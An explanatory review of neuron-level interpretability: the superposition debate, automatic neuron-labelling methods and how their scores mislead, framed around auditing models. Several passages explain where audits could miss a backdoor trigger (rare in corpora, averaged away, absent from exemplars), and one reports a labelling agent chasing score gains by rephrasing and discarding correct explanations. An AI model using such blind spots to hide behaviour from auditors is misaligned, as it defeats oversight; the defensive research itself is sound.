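If the full model's margin is 5, the margin with every unit ablated is 1, and the margin with only the chosen units left is 4.6, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. A second test ablated only the chosen units, which should remove almost all of the margin if the set is good. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, and it took about as many SAE features to do as well.

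Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, and Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices of method. Other researchers had measured the output of a whole MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already added together. Measuring the neurons' own activations reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. A better method of estimating each unit's influence closed the remaining gap. With the older method, SAE features still did somewhat better, so the finding of equality depends on the estimator. It also depends on the SAEs, which other researchers had trained, and on the use of simple sentences built from templates. Tests on two of Google's Gemma models also supported the finding of equality.

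A second experiment used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The researchers traced the answer to 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels, which they sorted by hand into six groups. Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of a set of 50 such questions, steering a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

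These results are good evidence that neurons can carry out recognisable steps. However, the 23 neurons were picked from a circuit of 257, most of which remains unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Cammarata's case against superposition

Cammarata helped build the original case for superposition but now rejects it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, he thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars is detecting a V shape that both share. He also disputes a famous circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Researchers had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from the combined activity of those neurons. Cammarata reports that nothing in the network does this,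 and he knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

He then retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features that developers had introduced to help deep networks learn. In the last layer, 99 to 100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If small networks relied on superposition, they should instead have packed more unrelated things into each neuron.

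This is a strong argument for InceptionV1, because it shows that the same task and the same number of neurons don't force a network to mix unrelated things. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more facts.

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They count *neuron poles* rather than neurons. In many newer models an activation can be negative as well as positive, so a neuron can either add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Each sign is a pole, and the two can do different jobs. Cammarata estimates that:

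- roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots;
- about 7% have two related jobs;
- about 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

He calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that these numbers depend heavily on how strong an activation must be to count. Counting weaker activations adds side meanings. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he studied smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

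Cammarata explains most offshoots by what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The result looks arbitrary to anyone who sees only the finished neuron.

A neuron that responds mainly to one concept may still be harmful. CLIP's neuron for the Middle East and terrorism could count as having one main concept and a related secondary one, but an auditor would be concerned about that secondary association. Cammarata's percentages measure whether the things a neuron responds to are related, so a high percentage means that labels should be easier to write. The percentages don't show how many neurons contain an unwanted association.

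### How much of the activity matters

The following month, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A shared expert also processes every token.

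For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2.0, it would have risen to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen by about 6%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

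They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more effect than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They then tested whether written descriptions could predict a neuron's activations.

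The 2.9% is as suspect as the scores that researchers used to report for SAEs. Bushnaq objected to those scores because a small change in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute, and the same objection applies here. The loss is also averaged over ordinary text, so if a backdoor's trigger appears once in a billion tokens, zeroing the neurons that respond to it would not visibly change the average.

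Moderate activations can matter as well. An inspector who looked only at extreme activations would have missed that CLIP's African geography neuron responds to ethnicity.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, with the rise in loss fixed at 2.9%. The first complaint was about the denominator. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched and uncounted. If it has 512 neurons, the share of neurons kept is (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512), or 18% instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all of the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

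The other result concerned size. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, which is what Goodfire's account would suggest. But the number of neurons they needed for each token went up:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
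| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Each neuron may well be easy to label, but nobody can read 286,000 labels to understand one token. The auditor's task is a little easier, because an auditor can search for a suspicious label without explaining everything the model does.

Neurons in an expert look unusually selective, but the router has already sorted the tokens they receive. In a further check on two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The Goodfire model might be different, because its choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing.

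### Judging a neuron by its output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) approached polysemanticity by looking at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output.

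Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, and a neuron that contributed different concepts in different contexts would not add to it. Neither does the "John" neuron, even though it is active on unrelated inputs. So the 1% is compatible with the older observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%.

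The "John" neuron also shows that an inspector needs both kinds of label, because each alone can mislead in a different way. An existing automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, and someone who knew only that the neuron adds "John" wouldn't know that it is involved in answers about password cracking.

They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons in different parts of a model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. An inspector may therefore still be able to read a fact that is spread over many neurons, but may see no effect when ablating one neuron at a time. In a companion post, they report that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained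 classifiers, which is close to what DeepMind found for SAEs.

### Who stands to gain, and what remains in dispute

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim that networks are easy to understand. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The case for neurons also draws on work from outside Goodfire. Arora and colleagues work at Transluce and Stanford, and Shone and Dunlap did their research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which would also benefit from showing that its models are safe. But the 90% figure is Goodfire's, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

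Some critics object to the larger conclusion. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate, because someone could label most of a model's parts and still have very little idea how they work together.

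Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria that researchers use. One is that the inputs that activate a unit form a coherent set, and another is that the unit plays a single causal role in the model's computation. The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron plainly fails the first, but there is a good case that it meets the second.

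Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both sides could be partly right. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression much more, since in the small GPT-2, 36,864 neurons all write to a stream of 768 numbers. If the neurons were in superposition too, she argues, interference would produce too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. One of her four reasons relies on results from a Goodfire method, so it is not fully independent support.

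All the language models in these neuron studies have public weights. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether the techniques work on closed models with undisclosed architectures, but thinks it fairly reasonable to expect that at least some of them would.

### What each choice makes visible and hides

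Neurons now look like the better place to start. They require no additional training, the model itself uses them, and their contributions add up exactly to each MLP layer's output. SAE features always leave part of that output unexplained, and a harmful association could be in the unexplained part.

Neurons cover only the MLP layers. Liu and colleagues traced typographic attacks to attention heads, which an inspector would have missed even after reading every MLP neuron in those models. An SAE trained on the residual stream can pick up what attention layers write there. It can also give a single label to a pattern spread over hundreds of neurons, none of which would look suspicious alone.

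Neurons can be more useful than SAE features for finding a backdoor. If the trigger never occurs in the text used to train an SAE, the SAE isn't trained to represent it and may not have a feature for it. An inspector could still find a neuron that responds to the trigger, but would have to notice it among hundreds of thousands of others.

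## How units are labelled

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. Each has a positive and a negative pole, so a complete set has 917,504 labels. One person spending five minutes on each would need about 38 years of full-time work, so researchers have automated the job. They choose a collection of text or images (the corpus), record each unit's activations on it, keep the exemplars, and turn those into words. Each step loses information that an auditor can't recover by searching the labels later.

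### What the corpus and the exemplars leave out

The research organisation Transluce has published labels for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew the exemplars from a million chatbot conversations and a 10-billion-token sample of web pages. They cut each text to at most 95 tokens, including a fixed 30-token header in Llama's chat format. This left room for 65 tokens, or about 50 words, which for conversations always came from the very beginning. The exemplars therefore could not show that a neuron responds only when a user repeats a refused request for the tenth time.

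The explanation of a neuron can also change with the dataset, which Shone and Dunlap list among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. In a corpus of medical papers, for instance, a neuron for measured quantities might look like a neuron for doses of medicine.

A neuron in a language model has one activation per token, so the inspector also has to decide how to rank whole excerpts. Choi and colleagues ranked each excerpt by its highest activation. This favours a brief spike over moderate activity throughout the excerpt, although a neuron that tracks the tone of a conversation might show the more sustained pattern.

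Researchers collected separate exemplars for neurons' most positive and most negative activations. One neuron activated most positively on text about the eastern Sierra and East Coast beers, and most negatively on text about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. An inspector who kept only the positive exemplars would have missed the neuron's response to the Pacific Northwest.

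The model that writes the label receives only 10 to 20 exemplars. Choi and colleagues took these from a third of the corpus. That third contains more than 330,000 conversations, plus web pages, so each label is based on at most 0.006% of the excerpts. They noticed that some behaviours depend on weaker activations, which their labels might not describe. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, found the same problem with SAE features. The strongest activations often suggested a clean pattern, while the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, looked different and much noisier.

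### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

The first automatic method was Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced for image models in 2017. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, describe how it works. It uses a dataset called Broden, whose images come with concept labels for individual pixels. A threshold turns a neuron's activations across the image into a map of where it is strongly active. The method compares this map with the pixels labelled as, say, grass:

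IoU = (pixels in both the map and the concept) / (pixels in either)

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, grass covers 300, and 80 are in both. The union is 100 + 300 − 80 = 320, so the IoU is 80/320, or 0.25. Network Dissection accepts a label if the IoU is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If the neuron is active on 100 pixels, the concept covers 100, and only 8 are in both, the IoU is 8/192, or about 0.042. The neuron gets the label even though 92% of its active pixels lie outside the concept.

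The method also can't give a neuron any label that isn't in the dataset. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, who would have to anticipate an unwanted association and mark it in thousands of images before the method could report it.

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, removes the need for labelled pixels. The inspector supplies any set of images and any list of concepts, and CLIP scores how well each image matches each concept. The method then looks for the concept whose scores best match the neuron's activations across the images. Here is an invented example with four photographs:

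| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activation | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| CLIP's score for "snow" | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| CLIP's score for "dog" | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The neuron would get the label "snow". An inspector can add a concept to the list by typing it, but has to think of it first. CLIP-Dissect also ignores where in the image the neuron is active, so a neuron for the sky above city streets might be labelled "street". It relies on CLIP to identify what each picture shows, and CLIP can mistake a written word for the object it names, so pictures containing text could produce a wrong label.

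### Writing a description for each neuron

MILAN was an early attempt to label neurons without a fixed list of labels. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) began by collecting 15 exemplar images for each of about 20,000 neurons in seven image models. They highlighted the regions where the neuron's activation was above its 99th percentile. For each neuron, three people then described what the regions had in common, which gave about 60,000 descriptions.

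The researchers trained two models on these descriptions. One estimates *p*(*d*|*E*), the probability that a person would write description *d* for a set of exemplars *E*. The other estimates *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would write *d* for any neuron at all. MILAN picks the description with the highest value of:

log *p*(*d*|*E*) − λ log *p*(*d*)

The second term favours specific descriptions over ones that would suit almost any neuron. One neuron in the study was active on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass without animals. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the candidates are "grass" and "grass near animals":

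| Description | *p*(*d*\|*E*) | *p*(*d*) | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 0.10 | 0.02 | −2.30 | −1.52 |
| grass near animals | 0.08 | 0.0001 | −2.53 | −0.68 |

With λ at 0, the formula picks "grass" because people are slightly more likely to write it. With λ at 0.2, the value Hernandez and colleagues used, it picks the more specific description. At the full weight of 1, it tends to produce clumsy phrases because it penalises common words such as "the". Scoring every possible sentence is impossible, so MILAN considers only 50 candidates to which the first model assigns a high probability.

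MILAN can produce labels such as "splashes of water", which has no clear equivalent in Network Dissection's list. But it does badly on things that were rare in its training data. It called brass instruments noodle dishes, and described a neuron for dog faces and cupcakes without mentioning the cupcakes. It also sometimes gave vague labels such as "similar color patterns", or described the background instead of the highlighted region. An auditor who relied on such a label could easily overlook an unwanted association.

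Bai and colleagues replaced the specially trained describer with general-purpose models. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, writes a caption for each exemplar and has GPT-3.5 propose five candidate labels for what the captions share. An image generator then makes ten new pictures for each candidate, and the network being inspected processes them all. The method chooses a label mainly by how strongly its pictures activate the neuron, and partly by how much they resemble the exemplars.

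The new pictures help separate things that occur together in the corpus. If every exemplar shows a shark in blue water, it is unclear from the captions whether the neuron responds to the shark or to the water. Generating pictures for "shark" and for "blue water" might settle this, although a picture of a shark will usually contain water too. In a large crowdsourced study, people picked this method's label as the best more than twice as often as its closest competitor's.

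### Using one language model to explain another

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied automatic labelling to language models, using GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 received each exemplar as a list of tokens, with the neuron's activation beside each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The researchers scored the explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

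Choi and colleagues kept this basic scheme but changed how each part works. They found that language models had trouble reading long lists of tokens and numbers, so they showed ordinary text with the strongly activating tokens in double braces. They also generated 25 candidate labels for each set of exemplars instead of one. They trained a version of Llama to predict the activations from each candidate, and kept the candidate whose predictions correlated best with the real activations.

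Candidate labels for the same neuron can have very different scores. Choi and colleagues show five candidates for a last-layer neuron whose exemplars include a financial notice, a bug report, and text in Russian and Italian. One candidate, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored 0.01, while another that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The low-scoring label sounds reasonable to anyone skimming the excerpts, and an inspector who generated only that candidate might well have kept it.

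### A worked example

The neuron and activations in this example are invented. The inspector runs six short texts through the model and records the neuron's highest activation in each. The inspector then divides each value by the largest, 8.0, and multiplies by 10 to put it on the usual scale.

| Text | Most active token | Activation | On a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| take two tablets every six hours | tablets | 8.0 | 10 |
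| a dose of 400 mg of ibuprofen | mg | 7.2 | 9 |
| the nurse gave her 5 ml of syrup | ml | 6.4 | 8 |
| two drops of arsenic in his tea | drops | 3.2 | 4 |
| the recipe needs two eggs | eggs | 0.3 | 0 |
| the train leaves at six | six | 0.0 | 0 |

The inspector keeps the top three texts as exemplars and marks the active tokens, so the first becomes "take two {{tablets}} every six hours". The explainer model generates two candidate labels, "doses of medicine" and "numbers with units". A second model then uses each label to predict the activations on four new texts.

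| New text | Real activation | Predicted from "doses of medicine" | Predicted from "numbers with units" |
|---|---|---|---|
| swallow one capsule daily | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| inject 10 units of insulin | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| the cable is 3 metres long | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| she sang all evening | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation with the real activations is above 0.99 for "doses of medicine" and about 0.08 for "numbers with units", so the inspector keeps "doses of medicine".

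But the neuron also responds to arsenic, and an auditor searching the labels for "poison" would not find this neuron. The arsenic text activated it too weakly to be among the exemplars, and a similar text would probably not have been in the scoring set either. Choi and colleagues scored each candidate label on the 20 excerpts with the highest activations in a fresh part of the corpus, plus 5 chosen at random. Such a set seldom includes moderate activations, so a label that ignores them can still get an excellent score.

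Transluce's method also uses the scorer's results to train the explainer. Choi and colleagues generated 50 candidate labels for each set of exemplars from 2,000 neurons, then trained GPT-4o-mini on the highest-scoring ones. The trained model wrote the candidates for the published labels. This training makes good labels easier to produce, but it also teaches the explainer to leave out whatever doesn't raise the score.

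Some neurons need more than one label. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that divides a neuron's activating texts into groups and looks for the best label for each group. In the invented example, the system might put medicines in one group and poisons in another, but only if the corpus sample included the poisons.

### Agents that run their own experiments

A human researcher who suspected that the dosage neuron also responds to poison would enter a sentence about arsenic and look at the neuron's activation. Labelling agents, which are language models that can use tools over many steps, work in a similar way, using their tools to experiment on the model under inspection.

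Parkhamchuk and Payne built such an agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and used it to label SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The agent looks at strong and weak activations, and at the words each feature promotes. It then forms a hypothesis and tests it in four ways:

- It writes texts that should activate the feature.
- It writes texts that should not.
- It writes pairs that differ only in the element it thinks matters.
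- It tries to break the hypothesis with awkward cases.

For one feature, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" alone would activate it. The word didn't, and the agent concluded that the feature concerned recorded evidence.

The agent could also steer features, but it rarely did. The researchers scored its labels by how well they predicted activations, and steering didn't improve those scores. In one run, the agent tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain. In several other runs, it found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. Overall, its labels scored about as well as those from Delphi, a standard labelling tool that doesn't run experiments. This is disappointing, though the scores may not reflect the improvements that experiments bring.

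Tigges and colleagues used research agents to label neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A model given only an agent's description of a neuron could write text that activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Even a large corpus can therefore lack the inputs that activate a neuron most. This is the best argument for letting agents experiment, because an auditor can't count on a rare trigger being in the corpus. However, if nothing in the corpus resembles the trigger, the agent has no particular reason to try it.

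Agents are also much more expensive. EleutherAI, the research group that develops Delphi, estimated the cost of labelling 1.5 million SAE features in GPT-2. The first three figures below are its totals divided by the number of features.

| Method | Units labelled | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, EleutherAI's estimate | SAE features | about $0.13 |
| EleutherAI, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SAE features | about $0.006 |
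| EleutherAI, using Llama 3.1 | SAE features | about $0.0009 |
| Choi and colleagues | neurons | about $0.046 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | SAE features | $0.39 to $1.70 |

Labelling every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B costs about $21,000 at Transluce's price and would cost between $180,000 and $780,000 at the agent's price. An auditor could save money by labelling every neuron at the lower price and using agents only on the flagged units, but this would miss the invented dosage neuron, since nobody would flag the label "doses of medicine".

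### Labelling a neuron by what it adds to the output

All the labels so far describe which inputs activate a unit, but this is the wrong description for some units. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better explained by the words those features make the model produce next. The automatic methods mislabelled all of these. Cammarata had a similar problem with a *Titanic* neuron that seemed to have several unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the labelling tool had looked only at the preceding text.

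The simplest way to read a neuron's output is the *logit lens*. A logit is the score a model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. The lens treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were the final one and calculates the score it would give each word. For a neuron, that score is *e*·*w*, the dot product of the word's vector *e* and the neuron's output vector *w*, as in Geva and colleagues' work on GPT-2. The highest-scoring words serve as the neuron's label.

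Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron shows why the sign of the activation matters. It is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its activation is the product of two numbers:

*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

Both *g* and *u* are weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. It acts as a gate that is open when *g* is positive, and the sign of *a* then depends on *u*. In the "John" neuron, the gate is open only when the activation is negative, so in practice the neuron adds −*w* to the stream.

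Suppose *a* is −2 and *e*·*w* for "John" is −1.5. The neuron adds (−2) × (−1.5) = 3 to the word's score, which makes "John" about 20 times as likely before rescaling. An inspector who read only *w* would find "John" among the words with the lowest *e*·*w* and wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses it.

This neuron helps the model answer "John" to questions about both a password cracker (John the Ripper) and a Gospel author. Transluce's label leaves out the name because the label describes the text so far, and the name has yet to appear.

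### From the logit lens to the J-lens

The logit lens treats a direction in the residual stream as having the same meaning in every layer. In early layers it often produces gibberish, because later layers transform the vector before the model uses it to choose a word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or *J-lens*, to correct for this.

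A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when an experimenter slightly changes each number in the stream at an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues calculated it for 1,000 prompts and took the average:

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>

Here *h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub> is the residual stream after layer ℓ at token *t*, and *t*′ is the same token or any later one. Because the average includes later tokens, the J-lens can pick up words that the model is inclined to produce further on, as well as the next word. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the two lenses give a neuron's output vector these scores for each word:

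logit lens: *e* · *w*

J-lens: *e* · (*J*<sub>ℓ</sub>*w*)

Suppose a toy model has a residual stream of two numbers, where the vector for "tea" is (1, 0) and the one for "coffee" is (0, 1). A neuron with the output vector *w* = (1, 0) promotes tea under the logit lens. But if later layers, on average, turn *w* into *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>*w* = (0.2, 0.9), the J-lens gives coffee the higher score.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise, and that the basic version of the method covers only concepts with a single token in the vocabulary. An association such as that between a nationality and illegal immigration would therefore show up, at best, as separate words.

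The averaging also creates a problem for auditors because it is designed to remove effects specific to one context. If later layers use a neuron's output in a harmful way only when a backdoor's trigger is present, that effect will barely change an average over 1,000 ordinary prompts.

Independent tests of the J-lens have given mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The Qwen result is more relevant to current models, but the GPT-2 result is a reason to compare the two lenses on the model being inspected rather than assume the newer one is better. Both groups tested the J-lens as a way to read the residual stream, so neither result directly measures how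 well it labels single neurons.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refined the method in *Circuits Updates*. They found that some tokens add a lot of noise to the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In what they describe as preliminary work, they report that it shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

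Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) label neurons from their weights, without running any text through the model. They observe that neurons with one coherent meaning tend to give extreme scores to a few words and scores near zero to the rest, a pattern that statisticians measure with kurtosis. Their method, ROTATE, rotates a neuron's weight vector to find directions with high kurtosis, which they call vocabulary channels. A neuron that promotes both drinks and weekdays might separate into one channel for each. Because ROTATE needs no corpus, it avoids the risk that a rare trigger is missing from the corpus. But it describes neurons in words from the vocabulary, so it would be a poor guide to a neuron that responds to something like the layout of a document.

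An auditor can use both sides of a neuron together. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) select neurons for safety work by combining the passages that activate them most, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens readings.

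## How to tell whether a label is right

A label predicts which inputs will activate a unit, so researchers can test it on inputs that the labelling model never saw. Since 2021, several studies have found that plausible labels, including some with high scores, fail when the test inputs change.

### Three kinds of test

*Simulation* is the test that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used on GPT-2 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where a model predicts activations from the label alone. Each prediction is an average weighted by the model's confidence. If the model gives a 60% probability to 8 and 40% to 6, the prediction is 7.2. The label's score is the correlation between the predictions *p* and the real activations *a*:

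*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

The sums are over every token in the test passages, and *ā* and *p̄* are averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Correlation ignores scale, so a label still scores 1 if every prediction is half the true value.

In *detection*, the model reads whole passages and predicts whether each one activates the unit. This task is easier, and EleutherAI found that smaller and faster models can do it reliably, so researchers can test many more passages.

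In *input synthesis*, a model given only the label writes new text meant to activate the unit, and the experimenter runs that text through the network. Synthesis can therefore test inputs that the corpus doesn't contain.

### How a wrong label gets a perfect score

Bills and colleagues mention finding a "don't stop" neuron. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a neuron activates at 10 on passages containing "don't stop" and at 0 on all others, but is labeled "the word 'stop'". In a corpus of a million passages, 1,000 contain "stop", and 100 of those contain "don't stop".

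| Test passages | Neuron active | Label predicts active | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 top exemplars and 5 random passages | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| the whole corpus | 100 | 1,000 | 0.32 |

The label makes no errors on the small test set because all the top exemplars contain "don't stop" and the random passages almost certainly don't contain "stop" at all. The chance that any of the five random passages contains it in another phrase, such as "bus stop", is about 0.5%. An inspector would need about 770 random passages for an even chance of seeing one that does. Yet the label is wrong for nine in ten ordinary passages that contain "stop".

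Huang and colleagues make the same argument about a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Their measurements suggest the problem is real. All 300 labels they tested had simulation scores of at least 0.8, but those scores had a correlation of −0.1 with their stricter measure. The narrow range of scores would weaken any correlation, but an auditor still couldn't have used the scores to pick out the best of these labels.

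*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) studied which scoring methods can detect such mistakes. It begins with six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active only on the pets. *Precision* is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. *Coverage*, which researchers usually call recall, is the share of activating pictures that fit the label. IoU is the overlap measure from Network Dissection.

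| Label | Coverage | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets a perfect score on coverage, and "dog" and "cat" get perfect scores on precision. Only IoU singles out "pet". A common check on labels is to show people a neuron's exemplars and ask whether the label fits them, but this measures only coverage.

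Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the metrics themselves. They took neurons with labels that fitted well, along with a record of which inputs each label applied to. In the missing-labels test they deleted half of the positive entries at random, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra-labels test they doubled the number of positive entries by adding random inputs, which makes it too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score after either change. Of 18 metrics, only five passed both tests:

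- correlation;
- cosine similarity;
- IoU;
- the F1 score, which combines precision and coverage;
- the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines them over many activation thresholds.

Correlation passed only when the researchers sampled inputs uniformly, in which case the extra labels lowered the score for 99.9% of neurons. When half of the test inputs were top exemplars and half were random, the score fell for only 60% of neurons. In another experiment, on neurons with known functions, ordinary correlation ranked correct labels above incorrect ones better than any other metric did, while the top-and-random version came third from last.

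This criticism applies to Bills and colleagues, who used five top passages and five random ones, and to Choi and colleagues, who used 20 top passages and five random ones. Choi and colleagues had a better labelling model, but that doesn't resolve the problem, because they chose the labels with the same kind of test.

Input synthesis has the opposite weakness of favouring labels that are too narrow, as Oikarinen and colleagues found. If a neuron responds to every day of the week but its label is "Wednesday", every sentence generated from the label will activate it, and the test won't show that it also responds to the other days. It therefore makes sense to use synthesis alongside simulation, since each can catch mistakes that the other tends to miss.

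### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8, or 0.6% of them. According to OpenAI's post on the work, the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's labels were also worse than those written by people. Scores rose when GPT-4 had to think of possible counterexamples and revise its labels, an early version of what labelling agents do now.

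By 2024, automatic labels were scoring better than human ones. Choi and colleagues labelled a set of neurons both automatically and by hand, and the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for the human labels. For one neuron that responds to terms from reinforcement learning, the automatic label scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic labels, because each was the highest-scoring of 25 candidates, while the human labels weren't selected this way. These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2023, because both the network and the simulating model had changed.

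The most recent results, from Tigges and colleagues on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, include all three kinds of test. In the detection test, a model given only a neuron's description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. This is far better than the GPT-2 results would have suggested, but random text is an easy comparison.

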